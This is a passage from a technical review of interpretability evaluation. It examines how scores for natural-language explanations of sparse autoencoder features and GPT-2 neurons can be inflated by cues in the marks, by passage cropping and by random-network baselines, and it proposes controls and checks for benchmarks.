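EleutherAI's current software, delphi, has a cruder giveaway. In the items that Chen rebuilt from its code, every silent passage of 32 tokens had a mark at index 24, compared with 4.3% of activating passages. Checking only that position gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

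Simulation has a different cue, the position of the peak. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91% of activating passages peak on the ninth token. One can therefore predict 1 for the ninth token of every passage and 0 for all others. If the feature is silent everywhere except on ninth tokens, this prediction has a Pearson correlation of

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

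where π is the share of tokens in the middle position and κ is the standard deviation of the activations at those tokens divided by their mean. With 20 equally strong activating passages and five silent ones, π is 1/17, κ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the correlation is 0.89.

On the real passages, where peaks vary and activation spreads to neighbouring tokens, the rule averaged 0.73. Simulators that were given the explanation did worse. On a set of 49 features, the rule averaged 0.72 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.39. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.48.

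The middle position gives away the peak activation only when passages are cropped to centre it. Neuronpedia's Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and the activation can peak anywhere in them, so always predicting a peak at the middle token gives a correlation of 0.003. SAEBench centres its passages but uses them for detection, which doesn't involve marked tokens or token-level predictions.

The last cue comes from mixing top-activating and random passages. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL include the passages, true activations and GPT-4's simulations for each neuron. For 400 of these neurons, Chen calculated the score for a simulation that assigns every token the true average activation of its passage. These scores averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

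Nobody could use that prediction in practice, because it requires the true averages. But the files list the five most active passages first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for all others scores 0.227. For one neuron in layer 12, this method scores 0.147, while GPT-4 scored 0.036. GPT-4 was not given the file order, but the comparison shows how much of a simulation score one can earn without knowing which tokens activate the neuron.

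### Splitting a simulation score in two

To separate the two skills that a pooled simulation score rewards, finding the active passages and finding the right tokens within them, write *a*ₛₜ for the activation on token *t* of passage *s*, *ā*ₛ for that passage's average and *ā* for the average over all tokens. Each deviation from the overall average has two parts:

$$a_{st}-\bar a=(a_{st}-\bar a_s)+(\bar a_s-\bar a)$$

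One part is the token's difference from the rest of its passage, and the other is the passage's difference from the whole set. The predictions *â* split in the same way. To get the covariance, one multiplies the deviations of *a* and *â* and sums over all tokens. The mixed products cancel, because the within-passage parts add up to zero in every passage while the between-passage part is constant there. Only a within-passage sum and a between-passage sum remain. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

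$$r=B\,\eta\,\hat\eta+W\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here *W* is the correlation between the activations and the predictions after subtracting each one's passage averages, and *B* is the correlation between those averages, weighted by passage length. η² is the share of the activations' variance that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The same arithmetic produced the misleading pooled correlation in the earlier example with three features.

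If a prediction gives every token in a passage the same value, η̂ = 1, so the within-passage term disappears and the score is *B*η. This score can't exceed η, and it equals η if the predictions are each passage's true average activation. For example, suppose two passages of four tokens have activations 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. The squared deviations add up to 14, of which 2 lie between the passages, so η is √(2/14), or 0.38. A prediction can score 0.38 by identifying the passage where the feature is active, without identifying the token.

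An explanation such as "legal contracts" can deserve this credit, because it may correctly describe which passages activate a feature without specifying the exact tokens. But the pooled score doesn't distinguish between identifying the right passages and identifying the right tokens within them. On the 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160. Chen found that 0.027 of this 0.037 lead came from the between-passage term and only 0.010 from the within-passage term. A comparison using rank correlation showed no lead.

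### A limit for rules that read only the marks

A similar calculation gives the highest balanced accuracy that any rule can get from the marks alone. Let *S* be whatever the rule reads, such as the number of marks. Let *p*₊(*S*) be the share of activating passages with a given value of *S*, *p*₋(*S*) the share of silent passages with that value, and *g*(*S*) the probability that the rule says "yes". The rule's balanced accuracy is then

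$$\text{BA}=\frac12\Big(1+\sum_S g(S)\,\big[p_+(S)-p_-(S)\big]\Big)$$

The sum is largest if the rule says "yes" exactly where *p*₊ is greater than *p*₋. Its value is then the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. No rule can therefore do better than

$$\text{BA}\le\frac12\,(1+\text{TV})$$

Suppose 60% of activating passages have one mark, 30% have two and 10% have three, while all silent passages have three. The total variation distance is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the limit is 0.95. A scorer reaches this limit by answering "yes" unless a passage has three marks.

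If the two distributions are identical, every rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5. A simple fix would be to give non-activating passages the marks of activating ones.

### Whether scorers take the shortcut

A test can allow a shortcut that no scorer uses. The same issue arose early in research on language inference, where Gururangan and colleagues found that one strong model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.5% overall to 72.7% on the questions that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, but accuracy might also have fallen because those questions are harder.

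Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the models more directly. They chose examples that a model could answer from partial input or simple word patterns and edited the context to change the correct answer. A model trained on the original data gave the new answer 75% to 90% of the time for seven of eight kinds of edit, and 42% of the time for the eighth. The model had therefore learned to use the context, even though it could often answer correctly without it.

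How much a model relies on partial input also depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced part of each input with the corresponding part of an unrelated example. Models trained on MNLI, another inference dataset, changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. Models changed their answers at least 97% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, although partial input is highly predictive there too.

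Chen ran the equivalent experiment on fuzzing by marking silent passages the way activating ones are marked and changing nothing else. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, as the limit predicts. Llama 3.1 70B's score, which was 0.861 with the original marks, changed by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). Gemma 3 27B scored 0.028 higher with the cues removed, though a quarter of its replies were unreadable.

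Llama's score therefore didn't depend on the cues in the marks. Running the model again had a larger effect than removing those cues, since Neuronpedia's stored score for the same model and features was 0.812. The figures of 0.969 and 0.838 don't show that the stored scores came from counting marks. Llama's remaining 0.86 must come from the text, the explanation or both, and this experiment doesn't separate them.

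There is some evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash relied on whether the middle token was marked. Within the same run, it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when that token was unmarked. For Llama, the difference in the stored results was under 4 points and could be chance. The passages with unmarked middle tokens are different passages, and may be harder to judge because their activation peaks off-centre. But in that case Llama should have had more trouble with them too. Neither model was less likely to accept an activating passage when it had as many marks as the non-activating ones.

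A scorer seems much more likely to take a shortcut after training on data where that shortcut works. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied language models that judge at which step an AI agent made a mistake. In one dataset, because of how researchers had inserted the errors, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

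Judges trained on the dataset's answers scored nearly 100% on the original data, while GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the dataset, was right only 59% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, and untrained judges lost at most 9.

The translation metrics fit this pattern. XCOMET-Ensemble, a top metric trained on human ratings, correlated at 0.75 with the source-only sentinel and 0.65 with human ratings. It almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of them as perfect or nearly so. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the metric and the sentinel were trained on much of the same data, which probably explains part of their similarity.

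Most explanation scorers are general language models given a prompt, which makes them less vulnerable to shortcuts than simulators trained on scored passages. Examples in the prompt may still teach a shortcut. Elazar and colleagues found that GPT-3 responded to a swapped premise 93% of the time without examples but 62% with three sets of examples, even though its ordinary accuracy rose.

### Whether the cues change the order of features

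A cue that raised every feature's score by the same amount would not change the rankings. Chen tested whether the position cue reordered features, using Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred passages and on newly cut passages without the cue. Chen decided in advance to call the cue harmful if scores on the centred passages agreed better with the middle-token rule than with Jev's scores on the new passages. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the rule and 0.73 with the new scores, so the test did not find the cue harmful.

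The test may not be sensitive, however. The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.52 to 0.06. Chen also planted a position cue in clean passages, and the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials with half the features affected. But the planted cue had raised the scores without changing their order much, so there was little harm to detect. Nobody knows how well the test would detect a real reordering.

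Jev's average score was 0.331 on the new passages, compared with 0.478 before. Either centring or length could explain the drop, since the new passages were also longer, at 64 tokens instead of 17. To separate the two, Chen cut the same occurrences of 43 features in four ways. Short passages scored 0.084 higher than long ones, and centred passages scored 0.006 lower than randomly cut ones. Length therefore explains most of the gap, at least for Jev.

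Evidence on comparing dictionaries is limited to one pair. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a Gemma dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.73 for one of 16,000. The count rule scores 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary, so a scorer that counted marks would tend to shrink the published gap. With Llama as the scorer, matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. However, the smaller dictionary scored slightly higher both with and without matching, by a margin that could be due to chance, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the published order.

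### Shuffled explanations as a control

A researcher can also check whether a scorer reads the explanation by giving it another feature's explanation. If the score hardly changes, it wasn't measuring the explanation.

For this purpose, Chen built ten clean passages for each of the 49 features. Five were taken from around places where the feature fired, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere, and five were random. Predicting that the peak was at the middle token scored 0.003. Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 and 0.019, so both models clearly use the explanation. Jev also beat the 0.166 available from predicting each passage's true average, but that result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Chen ran.

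Deleting the explanation is a worse control than swapping it for another because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a model may behave oddly on an incomplete input if it has never seen one. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages scored 0.526 with the explanation. The same model trained without explanations from the start scored 0.438, or 83% as much. But when the model trained with explanations was given a blank one, it kept only 12% of its score, which misleadingly suggests that the score depended almost entirely on the explanation.

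Shuffling also has limits, because a random explanation is usually about a different subject and a scorer can pass the test by matching words between the explanation and the passage. For the "don't stop" feature, the explanation "the word 'stop'" would easily outscore "legal disclaimers" while still being too broad. A wrong explanation can also lead a scorer to answer "no" every time, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 whatever cues the passages contain. The scorer might still use those cues when the explanation seems to fit, so the check needs to alter the cues as well as the explanation.

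A test can still have shortcuts even if a score on it beats every explanation-free rule that someone has tried. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model one more word, the last noun of the premise. The model then solved 15% of the SNLI questions it had previously got wrong, although the noun looks useless to a person. Chen's rules don't use the text, so they would miss a cue in the wording of the passages.

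### Four checks for a benchmark

Chen recommends four checks:

- **Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score, on the same items.** Chen counts a score as evidence about the explanation only if the scorer beats that rule with the real explanation and doesn't beat it with a shuffled one.
- **Cut passages at random offsets, and compute activations with the beginning-of-sequence token.** GPT-2's activations are distorted if this special opening token is missing. When Chen recomputed Neuronpedia's activations without it, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 with it.
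- **Draw the marks on silent passages from the same distribution as those on activating ones.** This applies only to fuzzing.
- **Report the within-passage part of a simulation score.** For Jev on the clean passages, 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within passages, so most of its score reflected finding the right tokens.

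## High scores on untrained networks and random dictionaries

Shuffling explanations tests whether a score depends on the explanation. Another control keeps each explanation paired with its feature but replaces the network's weights, or part of the dictionary, with random numbers. Scores should fall under this control if a high score shows that a feature reflects something the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the same check for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an image classifier relied on.

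### Pythia models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to, for five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
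- the trained model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- the trained model with noise as input, so that every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector

The noise version is a negative control. The network receives a different input each time a word such as "lemon" appears, so no feature can respond to the word consistently.

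Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 random features per SAE and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The control went through the same pipeline, so if Llama had relied on the number or position of the marks, the control would probably have scored above chance too.

Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control on a one-layer model and got the opposite result. Heap and colleagues report that explanation scores in that experiment effectively separated the trained model from the random one, and they suggest that model size explains the difference in results. In their own experiments, random networks scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed in larger models.

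It is less clear why model size should matter. Heap and colleagues speculate that larger dictionaries have more specific features, which are easier to classify. Their dictionaries grew with the models, from about 33,000 to 262,000 features. But when they gave the 1-billion-parameter model a dictionary 32 times smaller than usual, with fewer features active at once, the explanation scores stayed similar. Bricken and colleagues also used a harder test, in which the scorer had to predict how strongly a feature fired, so model size may not be the whole explanation.

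### Features that fire on a single token

Many features in any dictionary respond to one token and nothing else. To measure this, Heap and colleagues take the passages that activate a feature most and add up its activation on each distinct token *v*. If *p*ᵥ is that token's share of the total, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

A feature that fires only on the token "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, while one that spreads its activation over many tokens has a high entropy. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models but stayed low in the random networks.

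The appendix lists the entropy and fuzzing score of two randomly chosen features for every fourth layer of the largest model. These are the averages, each taken over eight features.

| Version of the model | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
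| Random weights and embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Before training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Noise as input | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

In the later layers, the random networks score higher than the trained one. With so few features this could be chance, but it would also be expected if the score rewards simple features. The trained and random networks differ clearly in entropy. Nine of the 16 trained features have an entropy above 0.4, compared with none of the 48 features from random networks. Four of those nine trained features still score above 0.8, including one that fires on parts of surnames.

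Entropy can't replace the explanation score, though, because the noise control's features have high entropy but mean nothing. Low entropy also doesn't prove that a feature is trivial. The feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" has an entropy of 0, yet it depends on context. The random networks seem to lack features with both high entropy and a high score, and seeing this requires plotting both measures.

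Single-token features survive in a random network because it still gives each token a consistent vector. Suppose that the input is **x** = *D***z** + noise, where **z** is a sparse list of which tokens or concepts are present and *D* turns that list into a vector. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\,\text{noise}$$

The list **z** is exactly as sparse as before, and only the directions have changed, so an SAE can still look for them. Real networks also have non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments in which a small random network with such a step seemed to make its input even sparser. They leave open whether language models mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

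### Faithful explanations of unlearned features

One of the random networks has a feature in layer 24 that fires on the word "vegetables". Its explanation, that the word "vegetables" appears consistently, scores 0.96. Although the network was never trained, the explanation describes what activates the feature, so a measure of input-side faithfulness should give it a high score.

The overlap in scores between trained and random networks is a reason not to infer from a high score that a feature is part of a computation the network learned. If features of random networks reach 0.9 about as often as features of trained ones, a score of 0.9 is almost no evidence of which kind of network a feature came from. The overlap isn't evidence that the scores fail to measure faithfulness. People usually rely on the inference about learned computation when they praise a dictionary for its high average score,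 but they don't need it to choose the better of two explanations of one feature.

Heap and colleagues likewise don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They allow that an SAE may be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs. They also cite Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games considerably better with trained transformers than with random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be a rare pattern in the input, so a random network has less structure to pass on from its input.

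Defenders of SAEs have mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE…*, a commenter summarizes replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the findings are valid but partly explained by the scoring pipeline. This defense of the dictionaries casts doubt on the scores, because if the pipeline inflates scores for random networks, it may also inflate them for trained ones.

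Some of the printed features are more troubling for faithfulness than the averages. One feature of a random network fires on the fragment "unted" in "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted", but its explanation, that the token "ol" appears in various words, scores 0.926. Another fires on "hand", mostly in the phrase "on the other hand", and its explanation, about body parts and things people hold, scores 0.917.

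One possible cause is that the appendix paired an explanation with the wrong feature. Another is that the feature also fires, more weakly, on tokens that the printed passages don't show. The scorer may also have judged the passages correctly without using the explanation. If it judges several passages at once and most have the same fragment marked, it can guess that those marks are correct. The noise control's features fire on arbitrary tokens, so no fragment repeats and the control wouldn't reveal this shortcut. Scoring the same features again with shuffled explanations would reveal it.

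### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's decoder holds the patterns **d**ᵢ that add up to the reconstruction, and its encoder decides when each feature fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i)$$

Here σ sets most activations to zero. The three baselines restrict what training can change:

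- **Frozen decoder:** the patterns **d**ᵢ stay at random values, and the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each **d**ᵢ can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the vectors **w**ᵢ stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. For 200 random features per dictionary, GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation from up to 15 strongly activating passages, then classified 50 activating and 50 silent passages. Average accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK dictionary and 0.88 for its soft-frozen version. The abstract gives these scores as 0.90 and 0.87 and describes the baselines as matching trained SAEs.

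The same BatchTopK dictionaries were evaluated with three other tests. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a text's language, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
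|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The word "match" overstates how well the baselines did. The abstract's 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and its 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained dictionaries on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained dictionaries did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. The explanation scores can't be tested for significance in a similar way because each comes from a single run.

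The choice of baseline matters even more for explanation scores. A detection score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. If only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn coherent firing patterns from 500 million tokens of a trained network's activations, so a high score is unsurprising. Freezing the encoder makes the firing patterns random, and only about 30% of the features in that baseline scored above 0.7. The detection score therefore did drop when the firing patterns were random. But since about 30% of these features still scored above 0.7, one well-explained feature isn't proof that training found it.

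The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary concept's direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 starting points. This shows that no pattern can reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it by luck. But a pattern can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point **u** and still turn toward a concept direction **y** at right angles to it:

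$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{u}+0.6\,\mathbf{y}$$

Its similarity with the concept is then 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves room for a lot of learning. However, the patterns in ordinary SAEs don't seem to move much at first either, which is a point in the baseline's favour. In one run, most patterns were still close to where they started after a tenth of the training, but explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end.

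A separate experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Planted features like these can't be used to test explanation scores, but the result makes it easier to believe that the frozen baselines reconstruct activations well. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing them on each measure separately.

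### What a dictionary's average leaves out

Even for a trained network and an ordinary dictionary, the average score weights all features equally, although a few supply much of the activation. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on each input, averaged over inputs. They then check whether dominant features are as easy to explain as the rest.

In their test, the scorer is given an explanation and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and must order the passages by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% and the others 64.1%. The plain average over all features would be about 63.5%, which overstates the dominant features' score by less than two points. The gap between dominant features and the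 others was larger in BatchTopK dictionaries, at 5.9 points, but dominant features scored no lower in two of the seven dictionary types.

A lower score could mean that dominant features have several meanings, or that they are harder to put into words. Zhang and Wang therefore also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, where no language model was involved. There too, dominant features were less likely to fire only within a single concept. This supports the first interpretation, though the effect in real dictionaries is modest.

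An average of explanation scores doesn't reveal duplicate features, because the scorer evaluates each feature separately. A dictionary with ten copies of one well-explained feature gets the same average as one with ten different features explained equally well. Zhang and Wang counted two features as near-duplicates if their decoder patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.7. They found that features in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

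Near-duplicate features can fire on different inputs. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired together at only 7 of the 366 positions where either was active, yet their decoder patterns have a similarity of 0.74. Each could have a faithful explanation and a high score, and someone reading both explanations would have no reason to suspect that the features were related.

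Yes-or-no scores also miss errors about how strongly a feature activates. For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct explanation with one that swapped the contexts of strong and moderate activation. Their ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, and a test that predicts graded activations did so for 67, but yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. The comparison favours the ranking test by design, because yes-or-no scoring cannot distinguish two explanations that predict exactly the same firings.

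## Whether scores reflect a feature's effect on the model's output

Apart from FADE's faithfulness measure, the scores examined so far measure only how well an explanation predicts when a feature fires. In an SAE, firing depends on the encoder, while the effect of feature *i* comes from its decoder pattern **d**ᵢ. If someone swapped the decoder patterns of the citrus feature and a feature for legal disclaimers, the detection, fuzzing and simulation scores would stay the same, because none of them uses **d**ᵢ. But turning up the citrus feature would now make the model write legal disclaimers.

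*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. Training links the two, since the decoder vector **d**ᵢ has to help reconstruct the activations on which the feature fires, but the link can be weak. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, which is hard to describe as a pattern in the input, and its detection score was 0.6. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the word "on" and certain verbs, and mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of".

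### The ablation score

Bills and colleagues proposed a score that takes the output into account. One runs the model on a text *x* but replaces the activations of neuron *n* with the simulator's predictions *s*(*x*), then measures how far the output moves. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

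Here *m*(*x*) stands for the model's next-token probabilities at every position. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over positions. In the denominator, the neuron is fixed at its mean activation μ. If fixing it there shifts the output by 0.010 on average and using the predicted activations instead shifts it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that do no better than μ.

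An error therefore lowers the score more where the neuron has more effect on the output. The predictions also have to be on the neuron's scale, which a correlation doesn't require. But the explanation still describes inputs, so if it predicts every activation correctly, it scores 1 even if nobody knows how the neuron affects the output.

Because the ablation score takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation score, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Some agreement is unsurprising, because both scores use the same predicted activations and perfect predictions score 1 on both. The finding supports using correlation in place of the ablation score, but it doesn't show that correlation measures whether an explanation describes a neuron's effect. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation of its method. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) later used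 ablation scores for image networks, with SigLIP as the simulator, and reported scores more than three times as high as those of earlier explanations.

### The audit of GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations against both what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the model's output. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

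For the observational test, they treated an explanation *E* as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001" and so on. The explanation is right if, for every test input *q*,

$$a(q)>0 \iff q\in E$$

where *a*(*q*) is the neuron's activation. To look for false alarms, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. To look for missed activations, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit. They checked the test sets by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

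Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0. One neuron that supposedly fired on days of the week also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to fire on days that didn't follow "on". Another, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on words for big changes.

Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This is weak evidence against the simulation score, because the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and even a decent score would correlate weakly with the truth over so narrow a range. The error rates are better evidence, though they may somewhat understate recall, since the test counts any activation above zero and the explainer had seen only the strongest ones.

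The intervention test checks whether neurons carry the concept that their explanations name. It uses tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly, such as continuing "The year after 2023 is". The researchers record a neuron's value *z* on a source prompt *s*, insert it while the model processes a base prompt *b*, and see whether the model now answers as it would for the source:

$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

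*M* is the model's state, and τ extracts the answer from it. If the source prompt is "The year after 2000 is" and the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The accuracy is the share of 256 prompt pairs for which the answer changes as expected.

Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that together cover 27% of all the explanations, and wrote two tasks for each. They then swapped groups of neurons, taking the top *K* per cent from each of three rankings: by the score of an explanation that named the concept, at random, and by how selectively each neuron fired on the concept's tokens in the test inputs. Ranking by explanation score worked about as well as random ranking, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Ranking by selectivity worked far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons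 that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using the explanations to decide which weights to edit might as well pick neurons at random. Yet the method that did find neurons with the right effect also used only information about when neurons fire. That method had the advantage of being fitted to the test inputs, but its success suggests that the explanations failed here partly because they were wrong about which inputs make the neurons fire.

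The evidence above concerns single neurons, many of them polysemantic, in a model from 2019. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's answer. Changing a single SAE feature, by contrast, can visibly redirect the text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B whose pattern points toward the word "hair". The model originally continued "She saw" with a woman dressed in black, but after the feature was changed, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess.

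### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues proposed a score for explanations of such effects. The explainer sees ten prompts with the tokens whose probability rose most when the feature was amplified, and summarises what the feature promotes. The model then continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A base language model reads each continuation, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and gives the probability that the explanation comes next. With *z* as the explanation, **i** as text generated under the intervention and **g** as normal text, the score is

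$$S=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{i}}\big[\log p(z\mid\mathbf{i})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{g}}\big[\log p(z\mid\mathbf{g})\big]\Big]$$

If "reputation" has a probability of 0.005 after normal text and 0.02 after the altered text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4.

A strong enough push makes almost any feature easy to explain, because the model ends up repeating the same few words. The comparison is fair only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, between the model's normal next-token probabilities and the altered ones:

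$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\mathbf{x})\,\|\,p_I(\cdot\mid\mathbf{x})\big)\Big]$$

For each feature, they adjust the amplification until σ is within about 10% of a chosen value.

The experiment had two controls, an SAE with 131,072 random directions and a shuffling of the explanations among real features. Real features with their own explanations scored higher than both, most clearly under stronger interventions. The random directions stayed uninterpretable even in late layers, where real features scored best. These scores distinguished real features from controls better than fuzzing scores did in the experiments on random networks, but the controls differ because here the network was trained and only the SAE was random.

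In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Fuzzing scored an explanation written from each feature's activating passages, while the intervention score rated a different explanation, written from changes in the output. The result means that features whose inputs are easy to describe have effects that are, if anything, slightly harder to describe. It can't show whether a good explanation of a feature's inputs also describes its effect, because nobody scored the same explanation both ways. Later papers nonetheless cite it as evidence that input-based explanations fail to capture causal effects. The correlation was also weak in early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout, and in the last layer.

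### Descriptions written from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did test the same descriptions on both sides. They compared the usual method, based on activating passages, with two output-centred ones. The first multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the largest entries in **w**, and an explainer summarises these tokens. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

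In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't, and the description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge sees the description and three sets of generated text, one produced by amplifying the feature and two by amplifying random features, and has to pick the set produced by amplifying the described feature. A judge that guessed would be right 33% of the time. Intervention strength is again fixed. A wrong description of a rare feature will usually fail the input test, because none of the ten sentences will activate the feature.

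These are the pass rates, in per cent, for three of the sets of SAE features.

| Description based on | Llama 3.1 MLP, input | Llama 3.1 MLP, output | GPT-2 residual, input | GPT-2 residual, output | GPT-2 MLP, input | GPT-2 MLP, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56 | 50 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 34 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20 | 48 | 24 | 43 | 6 | 38 |
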